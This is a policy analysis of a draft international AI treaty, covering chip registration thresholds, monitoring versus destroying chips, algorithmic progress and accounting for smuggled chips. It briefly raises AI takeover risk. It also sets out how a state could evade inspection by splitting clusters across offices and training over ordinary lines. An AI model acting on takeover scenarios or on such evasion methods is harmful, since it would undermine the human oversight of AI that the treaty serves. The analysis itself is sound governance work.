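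Plan A would also ban releasing further advanced models with open weights, according to a critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan "would still work OK" without that ban. This seems optimistic, because people could run a published model outside the whitesites, where nobody would audit it.

### Monitoring or destruction

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips but decided against it, because they did not think a longer breakout time was clearly worth losing the useful work the chips do, such as running existing AI services. More governments would also join a treaty if they could keep their most valuable computers.

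They also think that monitoring can work if chips are gathered in declared sites. They see this as the only feasible option short of destroying all the chips, because today's chips have too few security features to be supervised reliably from a distance. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables that would let a data centre serve users but not train anything large.

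Destruction would also be expensive. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so filling a data centre with 100,000 of them would have cost around $3 billion. Most AI chips belong to private companies, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. The MIRI draft raises this point about moving chips, but compensation for destroying them would be much higher, because owners could still use relocated chips remotely.

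In the first years, however, monitoring chips might cost nearly as much as destroying them. Under Article VII of the draft, when inspectors cannot tell whether chips are doing something prohibited, the owners must switch them off, and someone must keep checking that they stay off. Scher and colleagues describe research on verification as "nascent" and think owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring. Many chips might therefore sit idle until better tools were available. Their owners would lose the same income as if the chips had been destroyed, but the state could still turn the chips back on.

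The strongest argument for destruction is that it would give other governments more warning if a state broke the treaty. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could complete the 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run described earlier in about 26 days. If states had instead dismantled both their chips and the industry that makes them, Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary capacity. Other governments would then have years to notice and respond, instead of weeks. Scher and colleagues concede that their more permissive approach may not strike the best balance. They are betting that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would make up for the shorter warning.

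Destroying existing chips would gain a decade only if the factories also closed. If production continued, it would gain much less, because manufacturers could start replacing the chips at once. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (Krueger, 2026) argues for targeting chip production. The MIRI draft includes a milder fallback, under which a ban on making new AI chips could be considered if inspectors could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. Someone would still have to monitor the factories to check that they were not making AI chips.

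Better algorithms make both declaring and destroying chips less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 0.6 after three years to provide the same protection. Monitoring would then have to extend to offices and eventually homes. Destroying data-centre chips would not help much, because ordinary computers would become good enough to train the same models. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research on more efficient training.

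Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises another objection, comparing a growing stock of chips to dry wood. A treaty that holds back AI but lets chip factories keep running could leave the world with far more computing power if it collapses. If a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented AI systems from rapidly improving their successors, the treaty would have removed that obstacle and could make an AI takeover more likely than having no treaty. The added risk is small for people who already expect AI to destroy humanity, but much larger for those who think the danger is around 10%.

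As a partial answer, the MIRI draft lets its Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth but not for stockpiles. The earlier book version has no such provision. This seems one of the more valuable additions, although the cap is optional and both great powers would have to agree to it.

Plan A proposes a more drastic measure, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it could stop sending the messages. The United States would have similar power over China's chips. Neither country would destroy anything while the deal held, but each could ruin the other's AI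 industry at short notice.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives several reasons why governments might refuse. Each would put much of its economy at the mercy of its main rival, and the plan contains no procedure for settling a dispute before one of them uses its power. In the scenario, the two presidents resolve one disagreement by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. The country that relied less on AI chips might also see an advantage in wrecking both sides' computers. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air, but a dangerous training run gives no such signal, and experts would probably disagree about whether one had happened.

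The Plan A author who replied to the review did not dispute most of this, but argued that even a loose arrangement, with open research and a mutual threat, would be a significant improvement on the present, and invited the critic to propose better rules. That may well be right, but it doesn't address the risk of a false alarm. If two countries had already destroyed their chips, a false alarm could not panic them into crippling each other's data centres, though they would have given up the chips' benefits from the first day.

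## Registering chip clusters and moving them into monitored sites

A treaty that lets states keep their chips, as the MIRI draft does, depends on knowing where the chips are. Article V of the draft gives each state 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its larger groups of AI chips, move them to sites it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, and submit a register of them. Smaller groups can stay where they are, so the size threshold determines which groups must be moved.

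### What counts as a covered cluster

A group of chips is a covered chip cluster if its combined capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or a score of 15,840 in Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

990 × 16 = 15,840.

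Because the score multiplies speed by bit length, an H100 scores the same for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, even though it handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast. Sixteen H100s together score 253,440.

Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of three conditions: they are in the same place, the machines that hold them have more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between them, or they work on tasks together over a network. Scher and colleagues' examples of clusters that meet the definition include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building and every supercomputer. Two such servers hold exactly 16 H100s, which is too few to meet the definition, but a single eight-chip server of Nvidia's next generation, the B200, meets it because it is equivalent to about 18 H100s.

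The draft also covers hardware that owners could repurpose for AI, because there is no sharp line between AI chips and other chips. By the TPP formula, a high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 counts as about a third of an H100, so a tournament hall with fifty of them would be a covered cluster. Two unrelated firms with a dozen H100s each on different floors of an office block might also form a covered cluster, because the draft doesn't specify whether chips in the same place must also have the same owner. An annex could exempt such cases, but cheaters could then try to disguise their clusters as exempt ones.

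### From inventory to register

Each state finds and moves most of its chips itself. It has to choose sites that foreign inspectors can reach, and the draft suggests these be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. It must not spread its chips over so many sites that nobody can monitor them all, and the Coalition Technical Body can tell it to merge some. It should also try to keep AI chips at separate sites from ordinary computers because mixed sites are harder to check, although Scher and colleagues concede that separating them may not be worth the effort.

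Inspectors from other states may visit sites, compare documents with inventories and accompany domestic officials when chips are moved. The Coalition Technical Body may also demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held the chips at each stage of the move.

By day 120 the state submits its register, which lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers "where available", and the interconnects (the cables and switches that join the chips). The interconnects help inspectors judge whether a site could train a large model or only run one. Without serial numbers, a state could replace a working chip with a dead one of the same type and still pass a count.

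The state must then update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving AI chips, at home or abroad, it must give 14 days' notice and wait for the Coalition Technical Body to approve. Inspectors may observe the transfer. For an international shipment, the two governments settle the route, custody and receipt with the Body in advance. In an emergency, a state may move chips first and report it as soon as practicable.

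These rules make each register predictable from the one before. If a site listed 48,000 chips in March, then received 2,000 with approval, sent away 500 and had 300 destroyed under supervision, the June register should show

48,000 + 2,000 − 500 − 300 = 49,200.

If inspectors count 49,150, then 50 chips are missing. That is only about one in a thousand, but it is enough to put 16 chips in each of three rooms. Factory records could extend this check back to the day each chip was made.

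The procedure is weakest at the start. Registration and consolidation have the same deadline, so the first register may describe the chips only after they have moved. If a state diverted a truckload in the second week, inspectors would have no earlier register to check against. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by requiring states to declare their weapons in storage before moving them to be destroyed. The MIRI draft would be stronger if it required states to register chips in place before moving them. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues propose sending staff to major data centres on the first day to prevent smuggling. This would help, but most of the chips that have to move are in small clusters, which would have no such staff.

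### Why sixteen

The limit comes from the time a hidden cluster would need to train a prohibited model. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a format that engineers call FP8. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run gets half of this speed, which they consider realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then manage

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

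At that rate, the chips reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days and the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 731 days, or about two years. With 16-bit numbers and 40% of top speed, reaching the ban threshold would take five years, so two years is a cautious estimate.

A lower limit would be safer, because eight H100s would need four years. According to a footnote to *Article II* in the book version, 16 is twice the limit that the book describes as clearly safe, but is "likely still safe for some time yet". However, a lower limit would mean more clusters to find, and Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips. They chose 16 partly because lower limits looked increasingly impractical.

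### How better algorithms shrink the margin

Better algorithms would shorten the two-year margin. If they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years 16 H100s could match a 2025 training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 731 ÷ *g*ᵗ days. Keeping the two-year margin would then require lowering the limit to 16 ÷ *g*ᵗ H100s.

The draft's threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of models from 2012 to 2023. It considered only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. More recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold for all training, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

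MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates faster progress. It takes models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given benchmark score with less computation than any before them, and fits a trend line for each score. In the median trend, the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average of the trends gives 60. The post's overall estimate for the following year is a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI credits this work to Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, which appeared a month earlier and gave the factor of three.

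| Yearly gain | Time for 16 H100s to match a 2025 run of 10²⁴ FLOP, after one year | After two years | Limit needed after two years, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (MIRI draft) | 244 days | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 73 days | 7 days | 0.16 |
| 20× (MIRI's expectation) | 37 days | 2 days | 0.04 |
| 60× (MIRI's weighted average) | 12 days | 5 hours | 0.004 |

At tenfold progress, the limit would fall below a single gaming card before the end of the second year. No inspectorate could enforce that.

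There are good reasons to discount the higher figures, though. They measure catch-up, meaning how little computation a developer needs to reproduce an ability that somebody has already achieved. One way to catch up is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the computation. Distillation doesn't produce abilities beyond the larger model's, and the drafters are mainly worried about new abilities. Still, the MIRI draft leaves existing models in use, so a developer violating the treaty would always have a model to distill from.

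Benchmark scores can also overstate how capable new models are, because developers tune the models for the tests. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader thought it was reasonable that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 16 to 26 each year, but thought that rate was too high for algorithmic progress itself.

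Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older network design with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The same research implies that efficiency improves by a factor of only 2.23 a year at 10²³ FLOP, a run that 16 H100s could complete in 73 days. That is about the right scale for a hidden cluster, but the researchers extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to reach this figure. If much of the progress comes from better training data, as Epoch AI thinks plausible, small clusters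 may benefit more than the figure suggests.

A threefold gain is therefore possible, but it now looks like an optimistic assumption to base a treaty on. Progress may also have sped up since these estimates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from data OpenAI released that the error of the company's models in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs and better methods both reduce this error, so the figure can't be used directly as *g* in the formula.

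Algorithmic progress has already reduced the limit's safety margin. Scher and colleagues based their thresholds on the algorithms of August 2025, 16 months ago. To give the same protection today, the limit would have to be 3.7 H100-equivalents if algorithms have improved threefold a year, or 0.7 if tenfold. The draft's restrictions on research might slow this progress, but only once the treaty was in force, so negotiators would need to recalculate the limit shortly before signing.

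Afterwards, the head of the Coalition Technical Body could lower the limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it in the Executive Council. Every reduction would extend the rules to unregistered clusters, but the draft sets no new deadline for registering them.

A limit on what models can do, rather than on the computation behind them, would not weaken in this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the prediction error that Cotra and Denain examined. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Pretraining loss would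 be even less useful for deciding which clusters to register, because although inspectors can count the chips in a building, they can't measure the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet.

### What owners would have to do

Owners would keep their chips after consolidation and could use them for whatever the treaty permits. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay in place once they had tamper-evident monitoring equipment and better physical security. If a building could not be secured, its chips would have to move. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would send their chips to a larger monitored site and use them over a network. The appendix doesn't specify what happens to sites between those two sizes.

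Scher and colleagues do not consider this too onerous, because customers of cloud computing companies already work with chips they never see. That is fair for many owners, but less so for a hospital that keeps three H100 servers on site so that patient records never leave the building. The hospital would have to send its records elsewhere or get rid of one server to reach the permitted 16 chips. The draft forbids states from breaking up clusters to evade the rule, but doesn't make clear whether an honest sale would count as evasion.

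Governments could make the move easier by buying the chips or subsidising electricity at the shared sites. They would also have to find room for the chips, which would number 100,000 in a country with a thousand clusters averaging 100 H100s. At 700 watts each, those chips would draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and few data centres have that much power to spare. Scher and colleagues accept that consolidation may require new buildings and could take longer than finding the chips, so a single 120-day deadline for both looks unrealistic.

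### Starting with the largest sites

The notes to Article V suggest a staged alternative. States would have 10 days to declare and centralise data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 days for those above 10,000, and so on down. The appendix contains a different timetable, which starts faster and finishes much later:

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering clusters above this size |
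|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

This timetable conflicts with Article V, which it is meant to implement. A state that had not registered a 50-chip cluster by day 121 would breach the article but still be well within the appendix's deadline.

Staging the process, starting with the largest clusters, makes sense because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. They also hold most of the chips, so Scher and colleagues estimate that most chips would enter the register quickly, even though most clusters would take much longer. They compare this approach to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The drawback is that staging would give states more time to hide chips and set up secret sites.

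The appendix's deadlines leave some clusters enough time to finish prohibited runs before they must register. A cluster of just over 100 chips must register by day 100, shortly before it could finish one. But a cluster of 900 chips has the same deadline and needs only 13 days per run, so it could complete seven before registering. A cluster of 99 chips could finish six in the two years before its own deadline. The appendix requires all owners to report their clusters to their own government on the first day, so an honest owner could not exploit the gap, but a government that wanted to cheat could. It would make more sense to require a full international register early and stage only the physical moves.

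### Loose chips, split clusters and military sites

States don't have to register single chips or small groups of chips, but they must make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone gathers enough of them to form a cluster, mainly by monitoring sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such chip and sale but decided against it, because they don't expect many loose chips to remain once states have catalogued the clusters. Whether they are right depends on how thorough the catalogue is. The remaining chips will also matter more as algorithms improve, since a handful could then do what 16 did before.

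Deliberately splitting a cluster across sites is a more serious problem. Suppose a government puts 16 H100s in each of a hundred ordinary offices. No office exceeds the limit, so none has to appear in the register. If the chips work together on one model, they legally form a single cluster of 1,600 chips, however slow the connections between them. The draft also forbids states to rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring. These rules are clear enough, but inspectors would have no routine reason to visit any of the offices.

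Distance would not necessarily prevent the training. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. At two bytes per weight, a full copy takes 19 minutes to send over an ordinary office line of one gigabit a second. If each office trained on its own and exchanged weights with the others every four hours, sending and receiving would take up about a sixth of its time. All 1,600 chips could then reach 10²⁴ FLOP in around nine days. The main uncertainty is how much such infrequent exchanges would degrade the model. Researchers have already published methods for training in this way, and these would remain available even though Article VIII of the draft restricts further work on training outside monitored sites.

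The bandwidth test in the definition doesn't settle whether the hundred offices count as one cluster. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits a second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, which suggests that they had a single connection in mind. But the definition adds up the bandwidth between all the machines. Read literally, 26 offices with ordinary one-gigabit lines might together exceed the limit, and so might any large collection of home computers on the internet. If the test applies to each connection separately, the hundred offices fall well below the limit. The drafters would then have to rely on the third condition, that the chips work together, and proving this would take evidence from network traffic or from someone involved.

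The register still covers military and intelligence sites, even if their chips have nothing to do with AI. However, Article VII lets the Coalition Technical Body give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues think this would make the treaty easier to accept, but recognise that states may see the difference in treatment as unfair. A worse problem is that a government planning a secret training run would choose the place where inspectors see least.

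Monitoring from outside the fence could limit the damage. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh departing vehicles without entering the site. At a military data centre, inspectors could also meter the electricity. If a site declares 2,000 H100s, those chips should draw about 1.4 megawatts, so a steady load of 10 megawatts would need explaining. But a meter can't show whether the declared chips are training a model or simulating a warhead.

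## Checking chip declarations against fabrication and shipment records

Governments write their own registers and can leave chips out, so inspectors need a count from another source to check whether any are missing. The companies that make, ship and install AI chips keep records for their own business reasons, and many of these companies are outside the declaring country. Inspectors could use the records to draw up a material balance for chips, as OPCW inspectors can for chemical agents.

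### The balance and its remainder

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks uranium and plutonium in this way and calls the method nuclear material accountancy. Applied to a country's chips, it takes two lines:

expected stock = opening stock + chips made + imports − exports − certified destruction

remainder = expected stock − declared stock

The Agency calls the remainder "material unaccounted for". A positive remainder means the records show more chips than the state has accounted for. A negative remainder means the state has more chips than anyone recorded sending it, which points to a supplier missing from the accounts.

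Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out, so the expected stock is the number of chips ever made minus the number destroyed. Smuggling therefore leaves no gap in the world balance, provided that the country where the chips end up declares them. It appears only in the national balances, as a shortfall in one country and a surplus in another. If the first count is to be accurate, the treaty should probably let states declare smuggled chips without penalty.

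Nuclear inspectors don't treat every discrepancy in the accounts as theft, because their measurements are imperfect. In a reprocessing plant, operators dissolve spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, and some of it sticks to the pipes. The International Atomic Energy Agency expects the measurement error there to have a standard deviation of about 1% of the plutonium passing through. In a plant that separates eight tonnes a year, that is 80 kilograms. The Agency estimates that eight kilograms could be enough for a bomb. For inspectors to detect a loss 95% of the time, with a false alarm rate of only 5%, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard deviation. Somebody could therefore take around 260 kilograms, more than thirty bombs' worth, before the accounts reliably showed it.

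Finished chips, like sealed fuel assemblies, are much easier to account for than plutonium. Inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers, and the difference between the count and the records should be zero. Errors in a chip account come instead from chips that fail without a certificate, sales that nobody reports, and companies that record the wrong buyer.

### From wafer to data centre

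An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone switches it on, and each of them knows something different about it.

| Step | Who holds the record | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Making the wafer | TSMC for Nvidia and most other designers; SMIC for Huawei | Wafers processed and working dies on each |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks sold to each customer |
| Packaging | TSMC, with some work at outside firms such as ASE and Amkor | Packages completed and scrapped |
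| Testing | TSMC and test contractors such as King Yuan Electronics | Which chips passed, and at what speed |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Supermicro, Dell and others | Which chips went into which server, and who bought it |
| Border crossing | Customs services | Value, quantity, origin and destination |
| Data centre | The owner or cloud company | Where each server is, and when it was installed, repaired or removed |

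A factory prints chip circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. A wafer holds roughly 60 dies the size of an H100's, and some of them are defective. Suppose a factory processes 1,000 wafers and records 80% of the dies, or 48,000, as working. If 81% actually work, its records list 600 working dies as scrap.

Records from the next step can expose this. Each standard H100 needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which sit beside the die in the same package. The 48,000 chips would use 240,000 stacks. If the memory makers delivered 243,000, either the packaging line ruined 3,000 stacks or somebody built 600 extra chips. An inspector would ask to see the ruined stacks to find out which.

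Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, already does a rougher version of this from outside. It estimates how much of three scarce inputs the leading chip designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025: TSMC's most advanced wafers, its packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that comparing those amounts with what the industry could supply helps check estimates of chip sales.

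Accurate fabrication and shipment records can still name the wrong end user. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had apparently made the die for Sophgo, another Chinese company, which denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC knew how many dies it had sold but not who would end up using them.

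Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body would monitor the production of logic dies and memory, then packaging, testing and assembly, and then every sale and transfer until the chip is installed in a declared cluster. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because so few companies can make the chips. The design is sound because each chip is recorded before anyone can divert it and stays listed as outstanding until its serial number appears in a register. But Article VI covers new chips, and by the end of 2025 the world already had about 20 million H100-equivalents that nobody had tracked this way.

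### What one per cent amounts to

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later report, *Diversion and resale* (2026), implies a total of about 22 million. It estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, or roughly 3% of the world's stock.

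The stock has grown quickly since then. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the stock has kept pace, it is now around 50 million. The table below shows how many chips a small error would leave out, and how quickly they could reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP if gathered in one cluster. It assumes, as Scher and colleagues do, that training runs at half of a chip's top 8-bit speed.

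| World stock, in H100-equivalents | Error | Chips left out | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million (end of 2025) | 1% | 220,000 | 77 minutes |
| 22 million (end of 2025) | 2% | 440,000 | 38 minutes |
| 50 million (December 2026, extrapolated) | 1% | 500,000 | 34 minutes |
| 50 million (December 2026, extrapolated) | 2% | 1,000,000 | 17 minutes |

In a hundred days, 220,000 H100s could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to train the trillion-weight model from the first section about twenty times. But they would be hard to hide in one place. The chips alone would draw 154 megawatts, and a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips. Split into groups of 16, with one group per room, they would fill 13,750 rooms.

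An error of 1% would also be a good result. Suppose auditors have full access to company books and know total production to within 0.5%, or 110,000 of the 22 million. They think a million chips have failed or gone for scrap, give or take 150,000. The declared count is good to within 0.2%, or 44,000. If these errors are independent, they combine as squares:

√(110,000² + 150,000² + 44,000²) ≈ 191,000.

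That is slightly under 1%. By the 3.3 rule, cheats could hide about 630,000 H100-equivalents before the accounts reliably showed it, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for all the AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Most of the error comes from scrapped chips, even though they are under 5% of the total.

Chip counts are much worse without access to company records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on financial reports, company statements and press coverage, and in most of its ranges the high figure is about twice the low one. Its estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon's in-house chips. The paper concentrates on the five largest chip designers and omits smaller ones.

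Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want a system that would detect thousands of undeclared chips operating for several months. Five thousand H100s are 0.02% of 22 million, far too few for a material balance to detect on its own. Baker and colleagues would also use interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence. The balance is most useful for catching a large diversion and for estimating roughly how many chips are missing, which helps the people who search for hidden sites.

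### Chips that already go missing

US export controls have unintentionally tested this method. Since October 2022, the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and investigators have been comparing the chips that left the factories with those they can find.

Megaspeed, for example, a Singapore-registered company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000, which left about 50,000, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for. Nvidia later said that it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but nobody has published the second count, so outsiders still can't tell whether the gap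 is 50,000 or close to zero. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia reported visiting said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first adds up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then discounts doubtful cases and scales up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the amount each one probably sells, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power.

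The estimate depends heavily on two cases and on a guess about how much smuggling investigators catch. Epoch AI assumes they catch about a quarter, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Nearly nine-tenths of the chips on its list come from the Megaspeed case and a US indictment over servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer. If Nvidia really has found all of Megaspeed's chips, the list shrinks from 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000.

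Other estimates point the same way, but they are not independent. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI took its method of counting dealers from that work, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the same 2024 figure to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. More recent reporting suggests that all of these estimates may be too low. Grunewald cites two people who know a former Megaspeed executive and claim that the executive helped move about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. It is unclear how many of these were Megaspeed's own.

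Customs records should help check chip declarations, because every legal shipment is recorded twice, as an export and as an import. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports a far larger gap between Taiwan and China, with China counting 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan counts as exports to China.

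Much of that second gap has an innocent explanation. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went next, so when a Taiwanese server passes through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan and Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues infer that many are AI servers because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. These prices are reasonable evidence that AI servers are reaching China, but they give only a rough idea of how many.

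Paperwork for individual shipments reveals even less. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) traced 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips worth about $13.4 million in total, compared with billions of dollars in the other estimates. C4ADS had only six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents, so it expects the true volume to be much higher.

Inspectors can also check whether a buyer has enough electricity to run the chips. The Supermicro case includes about $2.5 billion of servers that reportedly went to a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald notes that they would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has a few hundred. An inspector with only the sales invoice could have asked where the buyer planned to run them.

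Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, he said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

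Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules, and he had obvious legal and commercial reasons to say so. But in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". This matters for a treaty because Nvidia probably has better sales records than any other company in the industry. If Nvidia can't tell where its chips are, inspectors won't be able to work it out from its invoices.

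### Dead chips, second-hand chips and Chinese chips

Broken chips also cause errors, because until now nobody has had a reason to certify that a chip has failed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, a rate of about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips. Technicians can get many of those chips working again, but if one fault in four were permanent, a stock of 22 million would lose about half a million chips a year. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because it expects them to have little effect while most chips are new. That is reasonable for an estimate with an error of tens of per cent, but not for one that aims at 1%.

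A state could also use unrecorded failures as an excuse, claiming that 10,000 hidden chips had burned out and gone to a scrapyard, much as Syrian officials did with the 75 missing cylinders. The simplest remedy is to count a chip as present until its owner hands over the remains. This won't work for chips thrown away before the treaty, so the first balance would have to include an estimate of them.

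Resale makes chips harder to trace because the manufacturer can't see who the later owners are. Chinese financing documents that Grunewald describes appear to show the AI company Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, an auditor starting from Nvidia's invoices would have needed the subsidiary's records to trace the servers to Moonshot.

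China's own chips pose a different problem because the main records are in China. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% has ended up in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's Ascend chips, has an estimated capacity of about 105,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre. Foreign analysts can estimate the size of a large site, but they can't audit the factory that makes the chips. Under Article VI, the factory would have to admit inspectors or stop making AI chips.

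For the years before inspectors arrived, serial numbers might help. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks. If a maker numbers its products consecutively from 1, and the highest number in a random sample of *k* is *m*, then a good estimate of the total is

*m* × (1 + 1/*k*) − 1.

If chips are numbered in sequence, an inspector who checked 200 of them and found that the highest number was 398,000 would estimate that the factory had made about 400,000. The Allies used this method successfully to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. For August 1942 it gave 327 tanks, while conventional intelligence had suggested 1,550. German records later showed 342. A company that expected inspectors could defeat the method by numbering its chips at random, but renumbering those it had already sold would be awkward.

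### What American law makes sellers track

The US government has mostly tried to control chips through licences. The rule the Commerce Department issued just before the Shenzhen summit requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand because of the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters don't need a licence to sell to qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, but they have to report the sale. The rule also makes it harder for factories and packaging firms to treat a chip from an unapproved designer as exempt, which addresses the weakness the Huawei die exposed.

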